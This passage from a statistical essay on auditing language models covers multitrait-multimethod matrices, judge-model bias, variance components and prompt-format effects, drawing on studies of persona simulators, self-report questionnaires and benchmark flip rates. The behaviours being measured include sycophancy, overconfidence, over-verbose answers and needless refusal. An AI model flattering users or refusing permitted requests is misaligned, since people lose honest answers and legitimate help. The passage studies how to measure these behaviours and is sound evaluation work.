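| | Sycophancy, forced choice | Overconfidence, forced choice | Sycophancy, judge-rated | Overconfidence, judge-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, forced choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Overconfidence, forced choice | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Sycophancy, judge-rated | **0.30** | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Overconfidence, judge-rated | 0.20 | **0.28** | 0.75 | (0.75) |

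Both dimensions still pass the first two comparisons. With 60 models, each dimension's correlation with itself across methods (0.30 and 0.28) is significantly above zero and exceeds the correlations between different dimensions across methods (0.15 and 0.20). Both fail the third comparison by a wide margin, because the two dimensions correlate at 0.70 to 0.75 when measured by the same method. A model's forced-choice overconfidence score therefore predicts its forced-choice sycophancy score much better than its judge-rated sycophancy score does. Sharing a method adds roughly 0.55 to the correlation between the two dimensions.

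The matrix would help distinguish between the two explanations for the agreement in Bosnjakovic's audit. If the explanation is skill at multiple choice, correlations between dimensions would be raised only when both dimensions are measured by forced choice. If developers had reduced all the failures together, forced-choice sycophancy should also correlate with judge-rated false balance.

This reasoning holds only if the methods have little in common. Judge models had already approved the items in Bosnjakovic's forced-choice test, so if the same judges rated the free responses, a shared error in how they identify sycophancy could affect both methods and raise the convergent correlation.

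Noise can also make a behaviour fail when there is no method variance. Suppose sycophancy and another behaviour truly correlate at 0.5, forced choice has a reliability of 0.9, and judge rating has a reliability of only 0.2. The forced-choice scores for the two behaviours then correlate at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while the forced-choice and judge-rated scores for sycophancy correlate at √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.42. Sycophancy therefore fails the third comparison because the judge's ratings are noisy. An auditor should report the reliabilities with the matrix.

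### Six personality traits in simulated users

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) applies the three comparisons to models that play a particular person. Developers use these simulators to test assistants without recruiting real users. The study covered 75 well-known people, 40 of them fictional, and six facets of the Big Five personality model: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination.

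The researchers scored each persona by three methods. The first was a self-report, in which the model rated 18 statements in character, five times. In the second, the model chose what to do in 30 situations, where each option had a preset score. In the third, it wrote free answers to 18 questions, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four models played every persona from five kinds of description, which ranged from raw dialogue to an explicit list of traits. Each of the 20 combinations of model and description provided 18 tests, one for each facet and pair of methods, for a total of 360.

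The convergent correlation, between two methods' scores for the same facet, averaged 0.73 and was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It exceeded the correlations between different facets measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and those between different facets measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. With six facets, each convergent correlation is compared with ten others for the second condition and ten for the third, and it fails a condition if even one of the ten is higher.

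The failures were concentrated in a few facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility, which account for a third of the 360 tests, passed every one. The other four facets passed all three comparisons in only about 52% of their tests. Creative imagination did worst, passing the second comparison in 33% of its tests and the third in 18%. Self-reported creative imagination correlated at 0.91 with the situational choices when the description listed the persona's traits, but at only 0.48 to 0.59 under the other four descriptions. Without an explicit list of traits, the model did not portray the persona's imaginativeness consistently, and much of the remaining agreement could have come from the measurement methods.

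Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on personas built from 200 anonymous chatbot conversations, 100 from each of two collections. In the first collection, 75% of tests passed all three comparisons, and in the second, 63% did. Creative imagination was again a weak facet in this analysis, and so was intellectual curiosity. Both belong to the same broad trait, open-mindedness, so some overlap between them may be genuine. The first collection had a lower average convergent correlation than the famous personas (0.69 against 0.73) but a higher pass rate. This is possible because passing depends on how far the convergent correlation exceeds the correlations it is compared with.

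The 360 tests provide much less evidence than 360 independent ones would, because the same 75 personas recur in all 20 combinations. The same model also produces all three scores for a persona. A habit that affects every persona equally doesn't change a correlation across personas, but a habit of making cheerful characters sound good at everything, in all three formats, does. The scores agreed less well with an outside source than with each other. Among the famous personas, self-report correlated at 0.80 with the situational choices and 0.71 with the free answers, but the three methods correlated at only 0.62, 0.57 and 0.52 with personality ratings by members of an online community. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from noise in the community ratings and how much from variation that the three methods share.

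### A questionnaire written for language models

In that study, the description of whom the model should play shaped both its self-report and its behaviour. Whether a model can describe its own habits is a separate question. Questionnaires designed for people are a poor way to answer it, because a mismatch between self-report and behaviour might only mean that human traits don't fit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, therefore wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as hedging, refusing and apologising. In 240 of them, the model rates from 1 to 5 how well a statement describes its typical behaviour. The other 60 describe a user's request and offer four possible responses.

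Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras used the first 15 runs of the 240 statements to look for factors and reserved the other 15 to check them. Because repeated runs of one model are not independent, each run counted as a fifteenth of a case, which left an effective sample of 25. The items were originally grouped into 12 candidate dimensions, but the analysis produced five factors that cut across them. Contreras kept the 100 statements that depended clearly on a single factor.

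Contreras used judgement in choosing five factors. Contreras's preregistered rule gave 19, but most appeared to be small products of the method, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the one with the most usable items and the best replication. The same five factors reappeared in the second half of the runs. Their loadings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.957 with the originals, above the 0.95 that researchers usually treat as equivalence. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 or higher for every factor.

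Both halves came from the same 25 models, so this agreement mostly shows that models describe themselves the same way when asked again. Dropping one developer at a time is a harder test. Whichever developer was dropped, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with their original factor, but the similarity for the verbosity factor fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. Formal measures of fit were also poor. The comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, was 0.65 even for the more lenient of two statistical models.

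Even within the questionnaire, the statements and the scenario items ranked the models in unrelated ways on matching dimensions, with an average correlation of −0.07. The questionnaire therefore failed Campbell and Fiske's first comparison before its scores were compared with behaviour. Contreras treats this as a sign that the two question formats trigger different response processes, and used only the statements afterwards.

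Contreras also presents correlations with a standard Big Five questionnaire as a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The largest was 0.53, and none of the 25 was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the two questionnaires share no traits and both use five-point self-ratings, so the matrix never compares two methods of measuring the same trait. The results suggest that the new factors differ from the Big Five, but they can't show whether the factors depend on the use of self-report.

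### Self-report against behaviour

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the 25 models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated every response on the five factors, except those from their own developer's models. A panel of 151 people used the same five definitions to rate 300 of the responses, usually about three people per response. Contreras then averaged the ratings for each model.

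| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report with human ratings | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, shows enthusiasm and rapport | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | Treats instructions as fixed, withholds its own judgement | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | Refuses or urges caution | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | Takes creative risks, answers clearly under uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.14 |
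| Verbosity | Adds detail, disclaimers and offers that nobody requested | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The −0.14 for guardedness was calculated from the corrected value. On average, self-report correlated at 0.09 with human ratings and 0.13 with judge ratings, while human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 with each other. Noise in the behaviour ratings therefore does not fully explain the low correlations for self-report. Guardedness is the clearest case because its human ratings were the most reliable of the five, yet raters judged models that described themselves as cautious to be no more cautious than the others.

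Verbosity is the only factor with a sizeable correlation, but its 95% interval includes zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also did not predict how many words a model wrote (0.12). The models may have a rough idea of whether they pad their answers, but a word count is a better measure of answer length.

Contreras concludes that human vocabulary can't explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, because the self-report items were written for language models. That is fair, but the difference in format could still be a cause, since the self-reports came from rating scales and the behaviour from open conversation. The behaviour ratings also rest on only 20 prompts, which Contreras first wrote for the candidate dimensions and later reassigned to the factors.

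### What a single factor allows

Responsiveness shows an odd pattern. Self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, although judges and people correlated at 0.59. To see whether these figures are compatible, suppose that one factor F drives self-report (I), human ratings (H) and judge ratings (J), and that nothing else links them:

I = λ_I F + e_I

H = λ_H F + e_H

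J = λ_J F + e_J

All scores have a standard deviation of 1, the loadings λ are not negative, and the errors are independent. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their loadings:

r_IH = λ_I λ_H, r_IJ = λ_I λ_J, r_HJ = λ_H λ_J

Multiplying the last two gives

r_IJ × r_HJ = λ_I λ_H × λ_J² = r_IH × λ_J²

Since λ_J² is the share of variation in the judge ratings that comes from F, it can't exceed 1. Therefore

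r_IH ≥ r_IJ × r_HJ

For responsiveness, the left-hand side is 0.18 and the right-hand side is 0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31 (0.32 with unrounded correlations). To produce these correlations, a single factor would have to account for about 170% of the variation in the judges' ratings, which is impossible. Given the other two correlations, a single factor could produce a correlation of at most 0.18/0.59 ≈ 0.31 between self-report and the judges, but the observed value is 0.53.

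Unreliable human ratings don't explain the difference, because random error in H lowers r_IH and r_HJ, and therefore both sides of the inequality, by the same proportion. With 25 models, though, chance could explain it. The 95% interval for the difference between the two sides runs from −0.36 to 0.07. In a direct comparison, self-report correlated more strongly with the judges than with people (p = 0.042), but this would not be significant after correction for the five factors.

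The first version of the paper reported that the correlation between self-report and human ratings was −0.01 on average and 0.04 for responsiveness, and concluded that no single factor could explain the pattern. Contreras later found that the code had not reversed the scores of items that run against their factor, including 11 of the 29 for responsiveness. The corrected version calls the pattern only suggestive. The main finding, that self-report hardly predicts behaviour, still held after the correction.

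If the violation is real, self-report and judge ratings share a source of variation that the human ratings lack. The first version suggested structured formatting and enthusiastic language as likely sources. The revised version tests this by holding response length, formatting and exclamation marks constant, which raises the correlation between self-report and judge ratings from 0.53 to 0.67. Contreras now suggests that, during training, models may have learned a common standard for how a helpful assistant sounds, and may apply it both when they describe themselves and when they judge others.

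The inequality doesn't show which side is right. Judges and self-report might both reflect some real part of responsiveness that people miss when they read a few answers quickly, and individual raters agreed poorly on this factor (an intraclass correlation of 0.18). But an auditor who validated a self-report questionnaire against judge models alone would see 0.53 and probably call that adequate convergent validity, even though a comparison with human ratings would be much less favourable.

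Satisfying the inequality is weak evidence in the other direction, because if self-report and judge ratings are unrelated, the right-hand side is zero and any positive correlation between self-report and human ratings satisfies it.

### Why agreement among judges doesn't reveal a shared bias

Judges who share a preference agree more, so the agreement that auditors often cite to defend judge ratings can partly reflect that preference. Suppose that 40% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from the construct, 40% from a preference that all the judges share and 20% from random error. Any two judges then correlate at 0.80. In a second panel, the construct also accounts for 40% of the variation but the rest is random error, so any two judges correlate at 0.40.

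Averaging three judges reduces the random error to a third but leaves the shared preference untouched. The correlation between the average score and the construct is

first panel: √[0.40 / (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20/3)] ≈ 0.68

second panel: √[0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60/3)] ≈ 0.82

The panel whose judges agree half as much gives the more valid score. Adding judges widens the gap, because that panel's validity approaches 1 while the other's can never exceed 0.71.

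In Contreras's data, the judges apparently agreed on verbosity partly because they all came close to rating length. The study set a minimum correlation of 0.65 between judges in advance, and verbosity passed at 0.66, along with guardedness at 0.83. But the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The definition of verbosity covers unrequested material, so a long answer to a question that needs one shouldn't count. The agreement check did flag responsiveness, where the judges correlated at only 0.53, but it would have done the same if their ratings had simply been noisy.

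Barring judges from rating their own developer's models, as Contreras did, guards against favouritism but not against a preference that judges from different developers share. To detect a shared preference, the auditor needs a measure that doesn't rely on model judges, such as human ratings or, for verbosity, a word count. This measure can cover a subset of the responses, provided the subset includes responses from every tested model.

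### Distances in place of correlations

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose rebuilding the multitrait-multimethod matrix from distances. They convert each response into a point in a common space, for example one with an economic and a social axis for political opinions. The traits are a model's position, the range of views it can express, and its stability. The methods are ways of changing the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or assigning the model a role. Nine existing measures then become distances, widths or proportions. Two of them are

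instability = (1/V) Σ ‖o_v − ō‖

misalignment = ‖ō − o_r‖

where o_v is the response to paraphrase v, ō is the average of the V responses, and o_r is the position the auditor wants.

Separating misalignment from instability is useful because a good average can hide erratic answers. If a model's four responses lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the target is (0, 0), its misalignment is zero although every response misses the target by 1. The instability score of 1 reveals this spread, which an ordinary correlation matrix would miss because it uses only each model's average scores.

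The proposal is less successful at separating trait from method. It treats an observed displacement as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, but distances add up only when the effects point in the same direction. A trait difference of 3 and a method effect of 4 at right angles to it produce a displacement of 5, and the same two effects in opposite directions produce 1. An auditor who knows only the total displacement therefore can't recover the trait and method parts.

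Sakhawat and colleagues have not tested the framework on data. Their matrix lists measures but contains no results from any model, and they assert, but do not test, that the three traits are independent. They restrict the framework to tasks where meaning changes gradually, which excludes arithmetic and code. They also acknowledge that a poor conversion from text to points would distort every distance. If a judge model does the converting, its biases become part of the space.

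Their score for differences between languages shows why it matters to test a measure on data. The score is the average distance between a model's mean positions in different languages, divided by the model's instability under paraphrasing. They interpret a value near 1 as no more than ordinary noise, but an average over many paraphrases varies much less than a single response. With 20 paraphrases per language, two axes and equal random scatter in every language, a model whose position doesn't depend on language would score about 0.32, so a score of 1 would be about three times what noise alone produces.

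The same division would interfere with a test of convergent validity. If instability is a real trait, models that are unstable under paraphrasing should also be unstable under translation. An auditor could check this by correlating the two across models, but would need to use the undivided distances. The language score has paraphrase instability as its denominator, so it tends to be low for models that are unstable under paraphrasing.

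## Separating a dimension from prompt format

An auditor who has settled on forced choice or judge rating still has to choose the instruction, option labels and system prompt. Changing this prompt format can shift every model's score by the same amount, which leaves comparisons between models intact. It can also shift some models' scores more than others. This unequal shift, which statisticians call a *model-by-format interaction*, can change the models' ranking.

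The table gives invented sycophancy scores for three models, with answer options either numbered 1 to 5 or lettered A to E. In the first pair of columns, changing the format only shifts every model's score by the same amount. The second pair also includes an interaction between model and format.

| Model | Shift only: numbers | Shift only: letters | Interaction: numbers | Interaction: letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
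| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Letters raise the average score from 2.4 to 2.9 in both cases. With only a shift, Model A is the least sycophantic in either format, but with the interaction it goes from least sycophantic to most. An auditor who reported only the average increase of half a point would miss this change in ranking.

To isolate the interaction, the auditor subtracts the model's average and the format's average from each score, then adds back the overall average:

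interaction = x(m, p) − x̄(m) − x̄(p) + x̄

For Model A with letters, this gives 3.3 − 2.65 − 2.9 + 2.65 = 0.4. In the shift-only columns, every interaction is zero.

A uniform shift still matters if a buyer uses a fixed threshold, as with the reversed false balance scale. In the shift-only columns, if the tax authority rejects any model scoring above 2.6, A and B both pass with numbers, but only A passes with letters.

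### The crossed design

Measuring both effects requires a *crossed design*, in which every model answers every item in every format. With ten models, 50 items and four formats, that means 2,000 responses per dimension. If Model A answered only numbered questions and Model B only lettered ones, it would be impossible to tell whether a difference in their scores came from the models or the formats.

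*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, treats each score in such a design as a sum:

x_mpi = μ + m + p + i + mp + mi + pi + e

Here μ is the overall average, and m, p and i are the effects of the model, prompt format and item. The paired terms are interactions. For example, mi is large if a model does unusually badly on one item. The last term, e, is everything else, including random variation between runs. The variance of each term is called its *variance component*.

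When the auditor compares two models on the same items and formats, p, i and pi cancel out because they affect both models equally. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends on four components:

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/n_p + σ²_mi/n_i + σ²_res/(n_p n_i))

where σ²_res is the variance of e, n_p is the number of formats and n_i the number of items. The result is roughly the correlation to expect, across models, between two audits that each draw their own formats and items. For a fixed threshold, the auditor would also have to count the variance from p, i and pi as error.

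Suppose the components are 0.30 for models, 0.10 for model-by-format, 0.20 for model-by-item and 0.40 for the residual.

| Formats | Items | Responses per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 0.92 |

The first row is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.004 + 0.008). Using ten times as many items shrinks the last two terms, which were already small, but doesn't change the 0.10, because all the items share one format. Even with unlimited items, reliability can't exceed 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Ten items in five formats give higher reliability than 500 items in one.

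An auditor who tests only one format can't distinguish the model-by-format interaction from real differences between models, so σ²_m appears to be 0.40. Split-half reliability would be about 0.40/0.412 = 0.97, although the true reliability for new formats is 0.73.

A single format can also make distinct dimensions look related. Suppose sycophancy and overconfidence are unrelated across models, but a format that raises a model's score on one raises it equally on the other. With the same variance components for both dimensions, their scores would correlate at 0.10/0.412 ≈ 0.24 with one format and 50 items. Increasing the number of items to 500 would raise this spurious correlation slightly, to 0.25, while using five formats and 50 items would reduce it to 0.06.

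With complete data, the auditor can estimate the components from mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom:

σ²_res = MS_res

σ²_mp = (MS_mp − MS_res)/n_i

σ²_mi = (MS_mi − MS_res)/n_p

σ²_m = (MS_m − MS_mp − MS_mi + MS_res)/(n_p n_i)

Small designs give very imprecise estimates of the interaction between model and format. With three models and two formats, MS_mp has only two degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval for its true value runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With ten models and five formats, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

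Once a crossed pilot has estimated the variance components, the main audit can use fewer responses. If the auditor uses a different set of ten items for each of five formats, the resulting 50 responses per model give a reliability of 0.90. This design is better than crossing ten items with five formats because it covers 50 items instead of ten.

### Format effects in questionnaires

By 2024, studies had shown that format could change scores a great deal. Sclar and colleagues found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points between formats of the same task, and Alzahrani and colleagues found that minor changes to the order of answer choices could move models up to eight places on a leaderboard. More recent studies have tested larger models and compared format effects with the differences that a test is meant to detect.

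In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a 2026 conference paper, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires to open models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They asked the questions in 250 random orders at temperature 0, so most of the variation in a model's answers should come from the order. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

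This figure describes answers to single questions, so trait scores could be more stable. The Big Five Inventory has about nine questions per trait. A standard deviation of 0.3 per question would become about 0.1 for the trait if a new order shifted each answer independently, but would stay at 0.3 if it shifted all nine answers together. Even then, comparisons between models would still be valid if each order shifted every model by the same amount in the same direction, but we can't tell whether it did from a standard deviation calculated separately for each model.

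In most of the experiments, the model's context included the earlier questions and answers, so reordering the questions changed the preceding conversation as well as each question's position. An audit that starts a new conversation for every item would avoid this source of variation.

Tosato and colleagues rewrote items that made little sense for a language model, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before. Step-by-step reasoning, another plausible remedy, generally made them vary more. Paraphrasing the questions added variation beyond that from reordering in the four largest models of that comparison, but not in the 19 smaller ones. The larger models' better consistency across orders may therefore not extend to new wordings.

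Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the effects of prompt format with those of an intended difference, the person the model was asked to play. They had 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, answer the same two questionnaires as each of five invented people. For each person, they used five wordings of the description, five task instructions, five wordings of each item and five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5, A–E and I–V. Combining these gave 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per item. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, rather than a single answer, and measured the 1-Wasserstein distance between the resulting distributions.

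On the Big Five Inventory, two prompts with the same meaning produced distributions that were on average 0.50 to 1.05 scale points apart, depending on the model. Instructions and option symbols usually mattered more than the wording of the item or the description.

To compare these effects with the effect of the person, Schwager and colleagues calculated the share of the variation that each component k explains:

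R²_k = (SS_total − SS_within(k)) / SS_total

SS_total comes from the squared distances between all pairs of prompts. SS_within(k) uses only pairs that match on component k, for example pairs with the same option symbols. If the symbols matter a lot, prompts that share them will be much closer together than prompts in general, and R² will be high. The artefact share is then

artefact share = Σ R²_format / (Σ R²_format + R²_person)

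where the sum covers the four components that shouldn't matter. The share exceeded 50% on many items, including some for the 14-billion-parameter models.

The artefact share combines the effects of four format choices and compares them with the effect of the person, so it would be 80% if all five had equal effects. It therefore doesn't show that any single format choice outweighed the person. The combined figure is still relevant, because a researcher who writes one prompt makes all four choices at once.

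The bigger limitation is that the artefact share includes only main effects, which are average shifts across all five people. A model could have an artefact share of 80% and still rank the five people identically under every prompt. Interactions, which could change that ranking, are part of the unexplained variation. Schwager and colleagues say this variation is large but do not break it down, although their fully crossed data would allow it. Their results are therefore strong evidence against taking a small model's score at face value, but much weaker evidence about comparisons between scores.

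The researchers acknowledge that the effect of the person may also be small because the descriptions reveal little about personality. One describes a 28-year-old who likes DIY, street photography and yoga, which gives a model little basis for rating, for example, how easily she gets upset. Low sensitivity to format isn't always a good sign. Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some parts of the prompt, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process them.

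Schwager and colleagues first subtitled their paper *Psychometrics in SLMs Measure Prompt Artifacts, Not Psychological Constructs* (SLMs are small language models) and described their estimate as a lower bound on the error. In the revised version they make a narrower claim, which fits the design better. The subtitle is now *Quantifying Prompt Artifacts in LM Psychometrics*, and they no longer claim a lower bound.

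### How often configuration changes reverse a comparison

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examined whether one model beats another, the result that matters most to a buyer or regulator. The study tested compressed versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks. One of them, XSTest, measures needless refusal, one of the tax authority's six dimensions.

The researchers varied four choices that an evaluator has to make: the prompt template, the number of worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of word choice, and whether to extract an answer from the model's free text or to compare the probabilities it assigns to the listed answers. Not every combination is possible, which left 48 configurations for four benchmarks and 12 for the fifth. For each pair of models, they calculated

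flip rate = min(N₊, N₋)/N

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of configurations in which the first model scores higher and lower, and N is the total. A rate of 0 means that the comparison never reverses, and 0.5, the maximum, means that each model wins half the time. The table gives the rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Subject | All configurations | Free text only | Probabilities only | Orderings found, of 6 |
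|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
| XSTest | Needless refusal | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.250 | n/a | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration. One ranking appeared only at the highest level of randomness, which is not a standard setting for this benchmark. The other five were still possible when Li and colleagues considered only more conventional configurations.

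Not all of this instability comes from prompt format. Randomness and the scoring procedure are choices separate from format, and the second matters a great deal on TruthfulQA. The three models kept the same order across all 12 combinations of template and worked examples when scored by probability, but the least stable pair swapped places in 36% of configurations when scored on free text. A buyer who saw only the headline figure of 0.479 might blame the prompt's wording for instability that depends largely on how the evaluator obtains an answer.

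The flip rate also ignores the size of the differences between models. Two nearly equal models will change places often even if format hardly affects them. Mistral and Qwen were close on TruthfulQA, averaging 0.519 and 0.540, but Qwen's score ranged from 0.140 to 0.693, so near-ties can't fully explain the flips. Mistral scored above 0.5 in 24 configurations and below it in the other 24, so with a pass mark of 0.5, whether it passed would have depended on the evaluator's settings.

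Li and colleagues also divided up the variation in the free-text scores. Differences between models accounted for 2 to 25% of it, the main effects of template, randomness and worked examples for 19 to 35%, and interactions for 41 to 54%. The interaction figure is less alarming than it looks, and can't be used as σ²_mp in the reliability formula, because it combines model-by-format terms with interactions between template and randomness and between template and worked examples, which affect all the models alike. The models' share comes from three models of similar size and would probably be higher in a more varied group.

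Larger models were less sensitive to prompt format on some benchmarks but not others. In a check with four configurations, Qwen's scores on XSTest varied by 0.346 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.068 for the 32-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, the range grew from 0.494 to 0.631. The larger Yi model showed the same pattern. Two model families are too few to establish a trend, but an auditor can't assume that a larger model's scores are unaffected by format.

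Mistakes in the evaluation code can look like format effects. Li and colleagues reran all their tests after a code review found eight errors. The most serious one cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the question in some configurations. After the corrections, individual scores changed by as much as 0.51, and Yi's changed the most on average. An auditor who hadn't found the errors could have concluded that Yi was unusually sensitive to long prompts.

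Evaluations with the same stated settings can produce different scores. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA with three popular evaluation packages, using no worked examples and no randomness. It scored 0.460 in lm-evaluation-harness, 0.617 in HELM and 0.677 in Inspect AI. The packages present the options differently and calculate probabilities over different texts. One uses the full answers, for example, and another uses the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of questions, so format alone doesn't explain the gap. A regulator trying to reproduce a score would need the evaluation code as well as the list of settings.

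### Which formats belong in the comparison

Format mattered much less in one of the tests described by Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing applies generalizability theory to language models and estimates how far an average score could be from the value that all acceptable items and prompts would give. Leaving out models, temperatures and repeated runs, the variance of an average is

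Var = σ²_i/n_i + σ²_p/n_p + σ²_pi/(n_p n_i)

A shift that affects all models equally counts as error here, because the question is whether a single score is accurate, not whether it separates models.

On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score. All the terms involving prompt wording together accounted for 2.7%, and average accuracy under the four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Averaging over four prompts had already reduced the prompt terms, which would account for about 10% with a single prompt.

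Messing also tried a fifth prompt, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. He left this prompt out because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses as wrong, the prompt terms would have accounted for 70% of the variance. One badly designed prompt can therefore make format the main source of error instead of a minor one.

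This helps explain why the studies seem to disagree. Messing requires all prompts to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method, so his 2.7% mostly reflects changes in wording. Schwager and colleagues found that wording mattered less than instructions and option symbols, and Messing's fixed answer format would exclude changes of symbol. MMLU questions also have correct answers that a capable model may know however the question is worded, whereas a model has no fact to retrieve when it rates its own personality. Neither result transfers directly to sycophancy, so an auditor needs to pilot the actual dimensions across the range of formats that the published claim is meant to cover.

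Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, directly estimates a model-by-format interaction, in a broad sense of "format". He compared 17 models under six *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model's system prompt and tools and runs it step by step. The interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Two equally good models would therefore typically differ by about √2 × 3.5 ≈ 5 points in any one harness, and a gap of almost 10 points would not be unusual. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none once Messing included harness variation.

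Messing also shows why collecting more data can make a single-format audit more misleading. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, one judge model with one prompt scored up to 2,000 comparisons. As the number of comparisons grew, the 95% confidence intervals narrowed around that one configuration's average. At 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all three judges and five prompts. Some of the error comes from the choice of judge, which mattered far more than prompt wording in Messing's safety data.

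### Averaging over formats or testing the deployed one

Averaging over several formats seems to be a simple solution, since using five divides the interaction term in the reliability formula by five. Schwager and colleagues suggest that averaging over all their prompts would remove the artefacts, though they haven't tested this. Messing has some evidence that averaging works. On MMLU, the error of a single-prompt strategy stopped falling once it had used every available question. Adding prompts at that point reduced the error further, to about half that of the single-prompt strategy.

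Averaging also makes results harder to manipulate. In the worked example, the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.32 points. A developer who tried five formats and published the best result would gain about 0.37 points on average from the interaction alone, or two thirds of the standard deviation between models. If the auditor chooses the formats and averages over them, the developer can't pick the best result.

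However, an average over formats still includes distortions from individual formats and effects that all the formats share. Messing's fifth prompt would have lowered the average for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Averaging over five multiple-choice layouts can't show how a model behaves in conversation. Bosnjakovic's audit shuffles the options but uses fill-in-the-blank passages throughout, so a model's score includes any tendency to respond unusually to such passages.

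An average can also hide what a buyer needs to know. In the interaction columns of the first table, Model A averages 2.65 and Model C averages 2.9, but with letters A scores 3.3 and C scores 3.0. The tax authority will run its helpline with one system prompt and one interface. If that setup resembles the lettered format, the tax authority would choose the wrong one of these two models by relying on the average. On this view, the interaction is useful information rather than error, because the buyer wants to know how the model behaves in the format it will use.

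Both arguments are right about different claims, and the variance components show how much the difference matters. For a claim about one particular format, the interaction belongs with the real differences between models, and the reliability of 50 items in that format is

(σ²_m + σ²_mp) / (σ²_m + σ²_mp + (σ²_mi + σ²_res)/n_i) = 0.40/0.412 ≈ 0.97

The figure is correct for the deployed format, though it was misleading as a claim about formats in general. The next table shows how closely different audits would track the models' true scores in the deployed format, assuming that this format is typical of the population from which the auditor draws the other formats.

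| What the audit tests | Correlation with true scores in the deployed format |
|---|---|
| 50 items in one other format | 0.74 |
| 50 items in five other formats | 0.83 |
| Unlimited items and other formats | 0.87 |
| 50 items in the deployed format | 0.99 |

A buyer who knows how the model will be used should therefore test it that way, since 50 items in the right format are more informative than an average over other formats, however large. A regulator or a publisher of general rankings can't do this because their readers will use the models in many ways. Averaging over formats is better for them, as long as they also publish the score for each format. Readers can then see whether a model's result depends on the format and find the score for the format closest to their own.

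The deployed format can still vary, because callers will phrase the same question in many ways and the tax authority, which controls the system prompt, may revise it after a few months. It makes sense to fix the system prompt in the test and vary the callers' wording, so that σ²_mp includes only the variation the authority can't control. After any substantial revision of the system prompt, the earlier scores become results from another format, and in the worked example their correlation with the new true scores would fall from 0.99 to 0.74.

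## Separating a dimension from the subject domain

Domain is harder to vary than format. An auditor can put the same question in four formats, but moving it from medicine to law makes it a different question. Domain is also easier to confuse with the behaviour itself, because people who write test items tend to use the first setting they associate with a behaviour, such as an office for deference to authority.

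### When each dimension has its own domain

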